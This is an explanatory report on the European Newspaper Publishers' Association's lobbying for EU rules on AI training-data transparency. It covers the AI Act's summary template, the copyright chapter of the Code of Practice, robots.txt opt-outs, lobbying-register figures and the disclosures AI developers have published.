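# The European Newspaper Publishers' Association and EU rules on AI training-data transparency

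## ENPA and what its lobbying disclosures show

The European Newspaper Publishers' Association (ENPA) is a Brussels trade body that represents newspaper publishers to EU institutions. Its direct members are national publishers' associations. It was founded in 1961 and has worked from Brussels since 1991, according to the Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe's *European Newspaper Publishers' Association*. Its president is François le Hodey, chief executive of the Belgian media company IPM Group. ENPA describes itself in an undated passage as speaking for 14 national associations in 14 countries, but in a 2025 letter it gave 16 associations in 13 countries.

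ENPA calls itself the largest representative body of newspaper publishers in Europe. It shares its executive director with the European Magazine Media Association (EMMA), and the two issue most of their positions on artificial intelligence together. EMMA says it represents more than 15,000 publishing houses and 50,000 magazine titles. News Media Europe (NME) is a rival or an ally depending on the issue, sometimes signing letters with ENPA and sometimes lobbying alone. It says it represents over 2,700 news brands in print, online, radio and television, through national associations from thirteen countries (News Media Europe, 2026).

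AI became a priority for all three because developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, on enormous quantities of text, including news articles. Much of that text is copied from the web. A publisher usually cannot tell from the finished model whether its articles were used. Since 2023 ENPA has pressed the EU to make developers disclose what they trained on and obtain licences for press content.

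### The law behind the demands

ENPA's case rests on two EU laws, the AI Act of 2024 and the Copyright Directive of 2019.

The AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, which is a model that can perform many different tasks. The provider is the company that develops the model, or has another firm develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. OpenAI is a provider, but a bank that uses OpenAI's model on its customer-service page ordinarily is not, at least for the duties that concern publishers.

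Article 53(1) sets out those duties. Under point (c), the provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for detecting and respecting rightsholders' stated refusals to have their works mined. Under point (d), it must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used for training. A newspaper that cannot find out what went into a model can hardly check whether the developer honoured its refusal, so publishers treat disclosure as essential to enforcing everything else.

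The refusal comes from copyright law. Copying an article normally requires permission, but Article 4 of the Copyright Directive makes an exception for text and data mining, which the directive defines as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information. Anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for that purpose without permission or payment, unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved the right. Lawyers call this a rights reservation, or an opt-out. For content on the open web, the reservation must be machine-readable so that a crawler (the program that collects pages) can detect it.

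A developer has no reason to pay for articles that the exception lets it copy for free. Once a publisher opts out by reserving its rights, the developer must either leave the articles out or negotiate a licence. In a discussion of press publishers, the Council of the EU, where national governments are represented, quotes the EU's intellectual property office as saying that rightsholders who opt out effectively could earn new revenue by licensing their work directly.

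All this assumes that the exception covers the training of generative AI, which is disputed. Point (c) of the AI Act refers expressly to the reservation in Article 4, which developers take as a sign that it does. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament (MEP) who led its work on the subject, disagrees. Voss (2025) wrote in *Draft Report on Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* that Article 4 was "neither drafted nor intended" to regulate AI training. If Voss is right, developers needed permission all along, even for works whose rightsholders had not opted out.

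Article 15 of the Copyright Directive also gives publishers a right over internet services' online use of their press publications, separate from the copyright in each article. News agencies have this right too when they publish. It lasts two years and does not cover hyperlinks or very short extracts. The mining exception also limits this right, so where the exception applies, a publisher that has not reserved its rights cannot rely on Article 15.

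### How the Transparency Register counts

The Transparency Register is the EU's public database of lobby groups. Registration is formally voluntary, but a Brussels trade association has little choice. Under the EU Transparency Register's *Guidelines*, commissioners and their private offices meet only registered lobbyists, and unregistered groups cannot get long-term passes to the Parliament or speak at its committee hearings. The broad definition of lobbying covers meetings, consultation responses, position papers, open letters and campaigns aimed at influencing EU policy, but not answers to an official's specific request for facts or expertise.

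A trade association declares its annual lobbying cost as a band, for the most recent financial year it has closed. To find the right band it adds up:

- the pay of the people who lobby, and a matching share of rent and office costs;
- campaigns, events, travel and consultants' fees;
- the lobbying share of any fees it pays to other associations.

An association with 25 employees, office costs of €100,000 and the equivalent of five people lobbying full-time would count a fifth of those costs, or €20,000, towards its lobbying costs. Registrants also report lobbying staff as full-time equivalents. Three employees who lobby for 40, 20 and 10 hours a week work 70 hours in total, or 1.75 full-time equivalents based on a 40-hour week. The form offers only five percentage blocks for each person's time, so registrants have to round each person's share.

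Registrants list the EU laws they target but do not divide their costs among them, so the band does not show which file the money went on. This is a serious gap for ENPA, because one figure would cover its work on AI and many other concerns. Its website carries a joint letter asking for a delay to the EU's deforestation rules, and ENPA and EMMA have together urged the Commission to leave digital contracts, subscriptions and personalised advertising alone.

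The figures are also good-faith estimates by the lobbyists themselves, though the register's secretariat can ask to see the calculation. It suspends a group that misses its annual update and removes the entry if another 15 working days pass without one. The rules allow the same money to be counted twice, because a company declares the fee it pays to its association and the association declares what it spent the fee on. The secretariat accepts this to avoid understating the total, so anyone adding up lobbying spending across a sector has to correct for the overlap.

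The Commission's own systems add meetings to each group's register entry. For years they covered only meetings with commissioners, their private offices and directors-general, the most senior civil servants. In January 2025 the Commission extended the duty to disclose from about 400 top officials to around 1,500 (Euronews, 2025). Kergueno's *New data, more corporate access?* (2025) describes the added officials as management-level staff. The change makes older and newer counts hard to compare, because a group's count could rise after January 2025 with no change in its access. Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU's ear?* (2026) counted 27,523 meetings between December 2024 and May 2026, more than during the whole of the previous five-year Commission, but some of that increase must come from the wider disclosure duty. Conversations with the junior officials who draft forms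 or guidelines still need not be disclosed.

### ENPA's entry and its accounts

Searches of the register and of LobbyFacts, a watchdog site that republishes its data, found neither ENPA's entry nor EMMA's. This section therefore lacks both associations' registration numbers, cost bands, staff, passes, listed files and Commission meetings. The entries do exist, because MP of the Week's *Axel Voss* (2026), a compilation of the meetings Voss has declared, links each association to its own register entry.

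Because ENPA and EMMA have separate entries, someone who works for both might be listed as half a post in each, or as a full post in one and not at all in the other, with their pay divided the same way. The same problem arises with a position paper that carries both names. ENPA's entry is therefore best read alongside EMMA's, but simply adding the two together could be misleading.

Signumi's *European Newspaper Publishers'Associatin* [sic], a page on a commercial business database, shows total assets of €354,688 at the end of 2023, nearly all of it cash. The association lost €94,212 that year, after a loss of €7,500 in 2022. Its 2023 gross margin, which in Belgian accounts of this type is roughly income minus bought-in goods and services, was €292,737. These figures come from the database, not the official filing. They cover the whole association and don't show how much it spent on lobbying.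 If they are right, ENPA is a small organisation that could not absorb many more annual losses as large as the one in 2023.

### Other publishers and the technology industry

Comparable groups declare modest sums. The latest figures for NME, in LobbyFacts' *News Media Europe*, are for 2023. The figures for the European Publishers Council, a club of chairmen and chief executives of large media groups, are older because LobbyFacts' *European Publishers Council (EPC)* stops in September 2021. Germany has its own register for lobbying of its parliament and federal government, and Lobbyregister's *BDZV* (2026) covers the country's association of newspaper and digital publishers.

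| Group | Declared annual cost | Full-time equivalents | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News Media Europe | €300,000 to €399,999 | 3 | 2023 | LobbyFacts |
| European Publishers Council | €400,000 to €499,999 | 2.5 | 2019 | LobbyFacts |
| BDZV (Germany only) | €360,001 to €370,000 | 2.75 | 2025 | Lobbyregister |

The BDZV row shows that one national association spends about as much on lobbying in Berlin as NME spends on lobbying the EU. ENPA's costs do not include what national associations spend on their own account. That spending can still influence EU laws, because governments vote on them in the Council, and persuading a ministry at home can be as useful as persuading a commissioner. However, BDZV may not belong in ENPA's column at all, since its German entry of June 2026 lists three memberships and ENPA is not among them. The link between MVFP, the German magazine publishers'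 association, and EMMA is clearer, because MVFP lists EMMA among its memberships in the Lobbyregister (2026).

Technology companies spend far more on lobbying. In October 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign for tighter lobbying rules, put the digital industry's lobbying spending at €151 million a year. The combined total for the three publishers' groups in the table is less than €1.3 million, even using the top of each group's spending band.

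That contrast is real, but it exaggerates the publishers' disadvantage. The €151 million covers a whole industry's lobbying on every EU file, from competition law to data protection, while the table covers only three associations. Big publishers such as Axel Springer and Bertelsmann also lobby separately and have their own entries. Publishers share the work with music, film and book organisations that want much the same from AI developers. EMMA's home page, for instance, carries a joint letter from creators' and rightsholders' organisations on how the EU should implement the AI Act. Each signatory reports its own costs for such a letter, so no entry shows what the coalition spent. A fair comparison would set all rightsholders' spending on AI lobbying against all AI developers', but the register does not collect those figures.

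### Meetings on the record

LobbyFacts lists 22 high-level meetings between NME and the Commission from March 2016 to April 2024, which gives some idea of the access a publishers' association gets. Two of the meetings concerned AI, and both were with the private office of Věra Jourová, then the vice-president for values and transparency. The first was on 27 November 2023, less than two weeks before negotiators reached a political agreement on the AI Act. The second, in April 2024, was about AI and copyright.

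For ENPA the best available trail runs through Axel Voss. As rapporteur, the member who drafts a text on Parliament's behalf, Voss was an obvious target for anyone with a stake in AI and copyright. MP of the Week lists 149 declared meetings between July 2024 and November 2025, and ENPA appears in four of them:

- 22 October 2024, on "digital files", together with EMMA and NME;
- 16 January 2025, at an event on online advertising, together with EMMA;
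- 6 May 2025, on copyright and generative AI, as "EMMA-ENPA", in a list of well over a hundred organisations;
- 1 September 2025, on the same subject, in a list of more than 120.

The only two meetings that Voss declared with ENPA specifically on copyright and AI were large gatherings that Google, Meta and Anthropic also attended. The October 2024 conversation may have touched on AI, but the label "digital files" is too vague to tell.

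Other organisations met Voss in smaller groups. BDZV met him on the copyright file four times between March and July 2025, three times alone and once with Axel Springer and MVFP. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, had three meetings of its own on the file, and OpenAI had one, in October 2025, after an earlier meeting on AI in general. These meetings suggest that Voss, a German MEP, was more accessible to German associations than to European ones, and that publishers did not lack access to him, though ENPA itself had very little.

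The annex to the draft report is weaker evidence still. In it, Voss lists those who gave input before the draft of 27 June 2025, including "EMMA-ENPA", NME, Microsoft, Amazon and Midjourney. But a long run of the names matches the attendance list of 6 May, in nearly the same order, which suggests that Voss's office worked largely from that list. An organisation could therefore have been included just for attending. The annex also omits BDZV, which had met Voss twice on the file in March.

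The log of meetings also has a gap. The last meeting it lists took place on 24 November 2025, although the compilation runs to June 2026. Parliament adopted its final resolution on 10 March 2026, according to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026). Either the rapporteur met no lobbyists in the three and a half months before the vote, or he did not publish the meetings.

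## Training-data disclosure in the AI Act and the summary template

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act did not require developers to publicly disclose their training data. Parliament added that requirement two years later, after the release of ChatGPT. Techyes' *Eu ai act disclose copyright training data report*, a copy of an April 2023 article from The Verge, describes the requirement as a late addition to the draft. Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023 would have made developers of generative models publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their use of training data "protected under copyright law".

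Negotiators kept the requirement for a sufficiently detailed summary but changed what it had to cover. Article 53(1)(d) applies to all "content used for training", whether or not it is protected by copyright. This widened the duty, but it also spared developers the very hard task of identifying protected content. Copyright arises without registration, so developers have no list showing which web pages are protected and who owns the rights.

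Recital 107, which sets out the law's purpose but creates no duties of its own, describes how much detail the summary should contain. Publishers can cite its aim of helping copyright holders and others "exercise and enforce their rights", while developers can cite its regard for trade secrets and its statement that the summary should be "generally comprehensive" in scope and not "technically detailed". It suggests, for example, listing the main datasets and describing the other sources in a narrative. The Act therefore left most of the decision about detail to the AI Office, the Commission department that oversees these models and had to draw up the template.

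### Disappointment, then support

On 11 December 2023, days after negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act, EMMA and ENPA's *Agreement on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) called the result disappointing. The two associations wanted clarity about "all sources used by the systems" and "a general and comprehensive documentation requirement". Jean-Pierre de Kerraoul, then ENPA's president, said that transparency was "only one of the necessary prerequisites" for AI and creative work to grow together in Europe.

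Within weeks, both associations joined more than 200 media, cultural and creative organisations in urging member states to approve the same text on 2 February 2024, when national ambassadors to the EU were due to vote. ENPA now described the Act's obligations as "a minimum basis" for making sure that developers respected creators' rights and asked permission to use their work.

ENPA did not explain its change of tone, but it probably did not want to put the Act at risk. The ambassadors were voting on the whole package, and France, Germany and Italy had argued in November for letting developers of the most powerful models regulate themselves. If the package had failed, developers would have had no disclosure duty, with European elections only four months away. Nobody had written the template yet, so publishers could also still hope for a demanding one. The ambassadors approved the Act unanimously.

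### What the template asks for

The AI Office consulted on the template from July to September 2024 and received more than 430 responses. Open Future, a think tank, drafted its own version with Mozilla, and CSPLA (2024), the French culture ministry's advisory council on copyright, published a task force's proposal for France to put forward. The Commission published the final template on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty took effect on 2 August. Providers must use the template, even for open-source models.

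The form and the guidance that goes with it are in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Its main parts are these:

| Part of the form | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|
| Overall data | A size band for each type of data, such as text or video, and the kinds of content included |
| Public datasets | The name of each large dataset and a link to it, with a general description of the rest |
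| Licensed data | Whether it has commercial licences from rightsholders and for which types of data, but not with whom |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are already publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Scraped websites | The crawlers' names, purpose and behaviour, the months of collection, the kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content scraped |
| User data | Whether it trained on users' chats or on data from its other services, and which services |
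| Synthetic data | Which AI models generated it |
| Data processing | Which opt-outs it honoured and how, whether it signed the Code of Practice, and how it removed illegal content |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type that the provider used. Small and medium-sized companies list only the top 5% of the domains they scraped or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

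The domain list covers only sites that the provider scraped itself or had someone scrape on its behalf. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, counts as a public dataset, so the provider only has to name it and link to it. A newspaper whose articles reached a model only through Common Crawl will therefore not appear in the domain list, even if the provider used many of its articles.

MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the scope of the 10% rule. The natural reading is that a provider ranks all the sites by the amount of content taken and lists the top tenth. The European Commission's *General FAQ* supports this reading, since it refers to the top 10% of all scraped domains. But a provider might argue that it need only list the sites that together account for 10% of the content.

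The two readings would produce lists of very different lengths. *EU Training Data Transparency*, a post by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, gives figures for FineWeb, a collection of web text from 4 million domains. A list of a tenth of those domains would have 400,000 names. If the list only had to cover a tenth of the content, fewer than 1,000 names would probably be enough, because the largest 1,000 domains hold 13% of the pages.

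The European Commission says it does not require a list of works because the Act requires only a summary and because the Commission had to protect trade secrets. It therefore asks for specific details only where people need them to exercise their rights. It asks for very little about licensed data, because those rightsholders already know what they signed.

The first reason is sound, since a list of billions of pages is not a summary. But it does not explain the 10% cut-off well, because even a complete list of domains would not identify individual articles. The cut-off depends much more on the trade-secret argument.

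The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a domain that is not on the list. A publisher can also seek a court order for information under EU rules on enforcing intellectual property, but it generally has to bring an infringement case first.

### A worked example

Suppose that a provider scrapes 2 million domains and must list the 200,000 from which it collected the most content. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) A regional newspaper keeps most of its journalism behind a paywall, so the crawler collects only 300 articles from its site. The site ranks 350,000th and is therefore not on the list.

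The summary still gives the publisher the name of the crawler, which it can look for in its own server logs if it has kept them. It also shows when the provider collected data, what kinds of site it scraped, and whether the provider says it respected paywalls and opt-outs. If the logs show the crawler fetching articles, the publisher has good evidence of copying. This is not proof of training, because developers discard much of what they collect, but copyright law restricts copying itself.

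Without those logs, the publisher cannot tell whether the provider took 300 articles or none, or whether any copying happened before or after the publisher reserved its rights. It can ask the provider, which may decline to answer. If the provider were a small company, it would have to list only 1,000 of the 2 million domains.

Most websites are small, so a newspaper with a large open archive would probably rank well inside the top tenth of scraped sites that the provider must list. The rule mostly leaves out small titles and sites from which the crawler took little, such as a newspaper whose archive is behind a paywall. A publisher that finds its site on the list knows that the provider trained on something from it, but not which articles.

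### The developers' case and the publishers' reply

Before the deal, six technology trade associations opposed new copyright duties in a joint statement, DOT Europe's *AI Act* (27 November 2023). They argued that EU law already dealt with the problem through the text and data mining exception and its opt-out. They also said that copyright did not belong in a law about health, safety and fundamental rights, and that no impact assessment had examined such late additions.

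The complaint about process is fair, because the Commission consulted on the template only after the duty had become law. The argument from existing law is weaker, since publishers had no routine way under copyright law to check whether developers obeyed an opt-out.

The statement did not mention trade secrets, which later had a large influence on the template. Reuters' *EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency* (2024) described training data as one of the industry's most closely guarded secrets. The concern has some substance, because a competitor that knew a developer's sources, their proportions and how it filtered them could avoid many expensive experiments.

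A list of domains reveals only the sources, and the template does not ask for their proportions or the filtering methods. The trade-secret argument is strongest for unusual sources that competitors have overlooked, and weak for well-known news sites. Developers may also understandably fear that disclosure will bring lawsuits, but that does not make the information a trade secret.

Hugging Face concedes that web-scale datasets are hard to document systematically, but it recommends listing the top domains because this gives outsiders a lot of information for little work. In 2021, Google DeepMind had already named the 20 largest domains in its MassiveWeb dataset, which together made up 15% of the data.

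The uncertain copyright status of web text would have been a serious problem under Parliament's 2023 wording. It is a weak objection to the template because the template covers both protected and unprotected material.

The publishers replied in the joint statement of December 2023, through EMMA's president, Mike Koedinger, rather than ENPA's. He said that thorough transparency was no obstacle to innovation and would not impose disproportionate costs, because "good technical solutions exist". He did not name any or estimate their cost.

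Whether Koedinger was right depends on what kind of documentation the publishers wanted, which EMMA and ENPA did not specify. A crawler needs the address of every page it fetches, so counting pages by domain should be easy. Recording who owns each article would be much harder, because a newspaper's website also carries agency reports and freelance photographs. EMMA and ENPA also did not say whether the documentation should be public. Records that only a regulator or a court could see would raise far fewer problems with trade secrets.

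In a statement issued without ENPA, News Media Europe was much harsher about the finished template, calling it "nothing more than a smokescreen". It demanded a list of every scraped domain, a breakdown of licensed and unlicensed datasets, and a binding right to request information, with deadlines and penalties. Parliament made a related demand for itemised lists in 2026.

NME was right that the template leaves most scraped domains unnamed, but it also said that companies could avoid disclosure entirely by invoking trade secrets, which nothing in the Commission's notice allows. The Commission took trade secrets into account when deciding what information each field would require, but did not give providers a general right to leave fields blank. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* was more measured. It welcomed the template's broad scope but complained that the Commission had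 "watered down" the detail, for instance by accepting wide size ranges instead of precise figures.

### What providers have published

For most of the first year, the largest developers did not use the summary template. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries as of 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the disclosure duty began, and Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that both companies had published only very brief descriptions of their training data.

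That changed as enforcement approached. The Commission's notice calls for publication by the time a model is launched, but Google dated the first version of its Gemini 3 Pro summary 2 July 2026, at least seven months after the model reached the EU market. By early December 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by researchers at Trinity College Dublin, had found 80 summaries, including ones from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Mistral.

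The tracker also lists 46 models that appear to need a summary but for which the researchers could not find one, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Sora 2. That count is provisional, partly because one summary can cover several models. Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* also notes that there is no official register of summaries, so a missing document may just be hard to find.

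Newspapers can learn very little from the biggest developers' summaries. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) fills the space for domain names with only categories, such as academic repositories, government resources and "community and general-interest sites". Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers Gemini 3 Pro, refers to educational, government, legal and research websites. Neither document lists the scraped domains or mentions news, though the template gives news sites as an example of what to describe.

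The models may still have learned from newspapers. OpenAI says it used text from Common Crawl, which could include news articles, but does not say which of the archive's many snapshots it used. Google does not name any public dataset.

OpenAI's other answers are not much more helpful. It says its crawling ran from roughly March 2013 to May 2026, but the company was founded in December 2015, so its own crawler cannot have started in 2013. On licensing, it added a third box, "Other", instead of ticking "yes" or "no". It explained that its partnerships may include the right to display content or access to material such as archives, and that it does not seek partnerships "solely for access to publicly available data". The crawler's name, GPTBot, is more useful, because publishers can block it or search for it in their logs.

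AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported in August that no provider had said which specific websites it crawled. The lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) found that Common Crawl was the only dataset Anthropic described individually.

The lab grades summaries on 242 measures, using a method developed by Blankvoort and colleagues. The transparency grade covers clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, and the usefulness grade covers how easily people can find and understand the information. In December, GPT-6 Astra had a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Gemini 3 Pro had a C+ and a C, and Claude Opus 5 had a C and a D+.

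A low grade does not prove that a provider broke the law. AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026) says OpenAI lost points mainly for giving general answers where the template encourages more detail. The graders also have their own views on what a good summary should contain, since Maximilian Gahntz, one of the method's three authors, worked on the earlier Open Future and Mozilla proposal. But the form's domain list is mandatory, and on a plain reading, OpenAI's and Google's categories do not meet that requirement.

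Some smaller developers did much better. Pleias, a French company, earned an A+ on both measures for one of its summaries, and the Swiss AI Initiative received an A and an A+ for its Apertus model. These results support the publishers' claim that good disclosure is affordable. They are less informative about trade secrets, because developers that make openness a selling point have less to lose by revealing their sources.

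### Enforcement

The AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026. It can order corrections and fine a provider up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information to providers on 24 August and has launched a complaint tool, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

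The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the summary template correctly, but it will not investigate whether the provider used a particular work. A publisher's complaint is therefore more likely to succeed if it is about a missing domain list than if it is about the publisher's own articles missing from the summary.

Providers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models they placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025. This later deadline covers the models that were on the market when ENPA began its campaign in 2023. If a provider no longer has some of the information, or could recover it only with disproportionate effort, it may omit that information from the summary as long as it explains why.

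## The copyright chapter of the Code of Practice

Besides the training-data summary, the AI Act requires providers to have a copyright policy under Article 53(1)(c), but it does not spell out what the policy should contain. The copyright chapter of the general-purpose AI Code of Practice does. The Code's other two chapters cover transparency, and safety and security.

### Who wrote the Code and what signing it proves

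Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Two law professors, Alexander Peukert and Céline Castets-Renard, led the work on copyright. Outside groups could speak at working-group meetings and comment in writing on each draft. The first draft, of November 2024, received 354 written submissions, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). Developers also had separate workshops with the chairs, though the organisers promised to share the minutes with all participants.

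The second draft followed on 19 December 2024 and the third on 11 March 2025. The final version came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline.

Signing the Code is voluntary. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published by the European Commission, explains that signatories can show they meet their AI Act duties by following the Code, while other providers must show compliance by other means. The AI Office supervises both groups.

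The final version of the copyright chapter, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, states that adherence to the Code "does not constitute compliance with Union law on copyright and ...". A newspaper can therefore still sue a provider that has signed the Code, and the court need not treat the Code as a defence. Publishers worried, however, that a weak Code would become the standard in practice, since few of them can afford to go to court.

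### The letter to Virkkunen

In January 2025, ENPA and other rightsholders' groups wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, to object to the second draft. Kroet reported in the Euronews article *Generative AI code contradicts copyright law, industry says* that 15 organisations sent the letter on Monday, 27 January. But the copy on EMMA's website lists 16, including ENPA, EMMA and NME. The others represent book publishers, picture agencies, and the film and music industries.

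Written comments had closed on 15 January, and the copyright working group had met two days later. The coalition went above the drafters by writing to Virkkunen. It said the drafters had ignored its comments on the first draft. It made four main objections and also criticised the planned summary template.

The first was about lawful access, which the mining exception requires. Under the second draft, signatories would have committed only to "reasonable and proportionate efforts" to ensure that they had it. The coalition argued that this replaced a legal requirement with a duty to try.

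Some participants read the same words the other way. One was COMMUNIA, which campaigns for users' rights and the public domain. Its account of the working-group discussion, *2nd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), says that a developer arguably satisfies the directive just by not using illegal means to access a work. On that view, a duty to make efforts to ensure lawful access adds to the law. Rightsholders, developers and civil society groups all questioned the measure, for opposing reasons.

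The coalition's second objection concerned datasets that developers obtain from others. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) asked signatories to make reasonable efforts to get assurances from the supplier of a private dataset that it had complied with copyright law, and to check whether the assurances were plausible. Without such assurances, especially for public datasets, signatories were to examine the dataset's description and a random sample of its contents. The coalition feared that a developer could escape liability by relying on a "flimsy" warranty from a supplier outside the EU. That fear was somewhat exaggerated, because a voluntary code cannot release anyone from liability under copyright law. The practical worry was better founded, because a supplier can easily give an assurance that a publisher abroad would struggle to test.

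Third, the draft favoured robots.txt, a way of telling crawlers to keep out, over other forms of opt-out. Finally, the coalition objected to lighter duties for small companies, arguing that copyright law contains no such exemption. It warned against excusing them from having a copyright policy, but the second draft still required one. The draft did excuse them from accepting complaints and from keeping some of the records that larger signatories had to keep.

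### How robots.txt works

Robots.txt is a plain text file that a website's operator places at a standard address on the site. It lists crawlers by name and the parts of the site each should stay out of. A crawler that follows the protocol reads the file before it collects anything. The file is only a request, so a crawler that ignores it can still fetch the pages unless the site blocks it by other means.

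A newspaper may want to appear in search results without letting AI developers train on its articles. It can add rules to its robots.txt file that block GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, and every other AI crawler it knows of. But the protocol allows any crawler that the file doesn't block, including one that a new developer launches next month. By the time the newspaper learns the new crawler's name and adds a rule, the crawler may have copied the whole site.

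The newspaper could instead block all crawlers and make exceptions for the search engines it wants, so the coalition's statement that publishers must block "per crawler" is not strictly right. But this approach also shuts out any search engine the newspaper forgets to exempt. And where a company uses one crawler for both search and AI training, the newspaper cannot refuse AI training without also refusing search.

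A robots.txt file also covers only the site on which it sits, and no amount of diligence changes that. When a newspaper's article appears on an aggregator or a partner's website, that site's operator decides which crawlers may collect it.

The chair of the working group defended the preference for robots.txt by saying it was the only technical solution in large-scale use. Crawlers that visit millions of sites do need an instruction they can read the same way everywhere, which a sentence in a newspaper's terms and conditions does not provide. But this only justifies making robots.txt the minimum, not a weaker commitment to any better protocol that might follow. Both COMMUNIA and the publishers objected to that weaker commitment.

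### The third draft

The coalition also rejected the third draft. In a joint statement on 28 March 2025, reproduced by the performers' organisation AEPO-ARTIS (2025), it concluded that "no Code would be better than the fundamentally flawed third draft". ENPA was one of the 38 signatories, which now included unions and associations of journalists, actors, musicians and writers. These groups do not always agree with publishers about who should be paid.

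That position was risky. Without a Code, providers would still have had to comply with Article 53, and the Act would have let the Commission write common rules instead. But nothing guaranteed that those rules would have been stricter, and publishers would have had no complaints procedure in the meantime. The statement makes more sense as a bargaining position than as a preference. When asked about it, the Commission repeated that the Code was a compromise and that it would judge the final draft (Meyer, 2025, *Publishers, journalists, and film producers attack ‘fundamentally flawed’ plan*, Fortune).

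ENPA and EMMA set out more ambitious demands of their own on 3 May 2025, World Press Freedom Day. They wanted AI providers to disclose when and how they used media content, "in training or any other purposes", and to obtain authorisation or licences "with fair remuneration" (EMMA and ENPA, 2025). They asked the Commission to make these requirements central to the Code and the summary template. They also called for labels on purely AI-generated material and guarantees that people could find trusted press sources in AI services.

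The Code could hardly have provided most of this, because its copyright chapter only explains how to comply with Article 53(1)(c) and could not have created a duty to pay for licences where copyright law imposed none.

### What changed between the drafts

The January letter is a better basis for comparison because its objections were about specific measures. The table tracks each objection through the second draft, the third draft (Peukert and Castets-Renard, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*), and the final text. The last column compares the final text with the second draft.

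| What the coalition asked | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A firm duty of lawful access | Reasonable efforts to ensure it | No bypassing paywalls; reasonable efforts to avoid piracy sites | No bypassing paywalls; no crawling of sites that European courts or authorities recognise as persistent infringers | Towards |
| Stronger checks on third-party datasets | Reasonable efforts to get assurances or check samples | Reasonable efforts to learn whether the crawlers obeyed robots.txt | No measure | Away |
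| No preference for robots.txt | Full commitment to robots.txt, best efforts for other protocols | The same | Full commitment to robots.txt and to other protocols that meet certain conditions | Towards |
| The same duties for small firms | No duty to accept complaints; fewer records | No specific exemptions, but size counts in judging what is proportionate | The same as the third draft | Towards |

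On three of the four points, the text moved towards what ENPA's coalition had asked for. ENPA does not deserve all the credit, because COMMUNIA had asked for the same change on opt-outs and developers had also disliked the lawful-access measure.

The paywall commitment is the most useful one for newspapers because it expressly covers restrictions imposed by "subscription models or paywalls". It is still narrower than a general duty of lawful access because it applies only to web crawling. Crawlers can also access a site that copies newspaper articles without permission until a court or public authority has recognised the site as a persistent infringer.

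The loss on datasets is probably more important than any of the gains. The final commitments on paywalls and opt-outs apply only when a signatory crawls the web itself or has someone crawl on its behalf, a limit that COMMUNIA (2025) had criticised in the third draft. A developer that downloads Common Crawl's archive appears to fall outside them. The final text adds that copyright law, including the rules on opt-outs, still applies to material scraped by third parties. Publishers therefore keep their legal rights, but signatories make no commitment to check that material.

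The coalition may have helped bring this about. COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that the chair considered dropping the checks because every category of stakeholder had criticised them. Publishers had called them too weak and developers too burdensome. The drafters eventually deleted the checks, which removed the flimsy warranty the coalition had complained about without replacing it.

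The second draft would have let a publisher complain to a signatory about the unauthorised use of a particular article, but from the third draft on, it could complain only that the signatory had broken its commitments under the chapter. A newspaper can use this procedure if OpenAI's GPTBot ignores its robots.txt file, but probably not if OpenAI obtained its articles from Common Crawl. However, the final text added a requirement that signatories deal with complaints diligently and within a reasonable time.

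Signatories must also use appropriate safeguards to stop their models from reproducing protected training content in ways that infringe copyright. Under the third draft, they would only have had to make reasonable efforts to prevent memorisation that led to repeated infringement. The final rule protects a newspaper from a chatbot that reproduces its articles, but not from one that summarises the facts in them.

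The second draft would have required signatories to publish a summary of their copyright policy, but the final text only encourages it. Under the final Measure 1.3, signatories do commit to publishing information about their crawlers and how they respect opt-outs, and to giving rightsholders a way to receive automatic updates. The third draft had mentioned publication only as an example. COMMUNIA therefore overstated the change when it concluded that the drafters had left behind "all public disclosure commitments". If signatories provide them, automatic updates would help newspapers that have to block crawlers by name.

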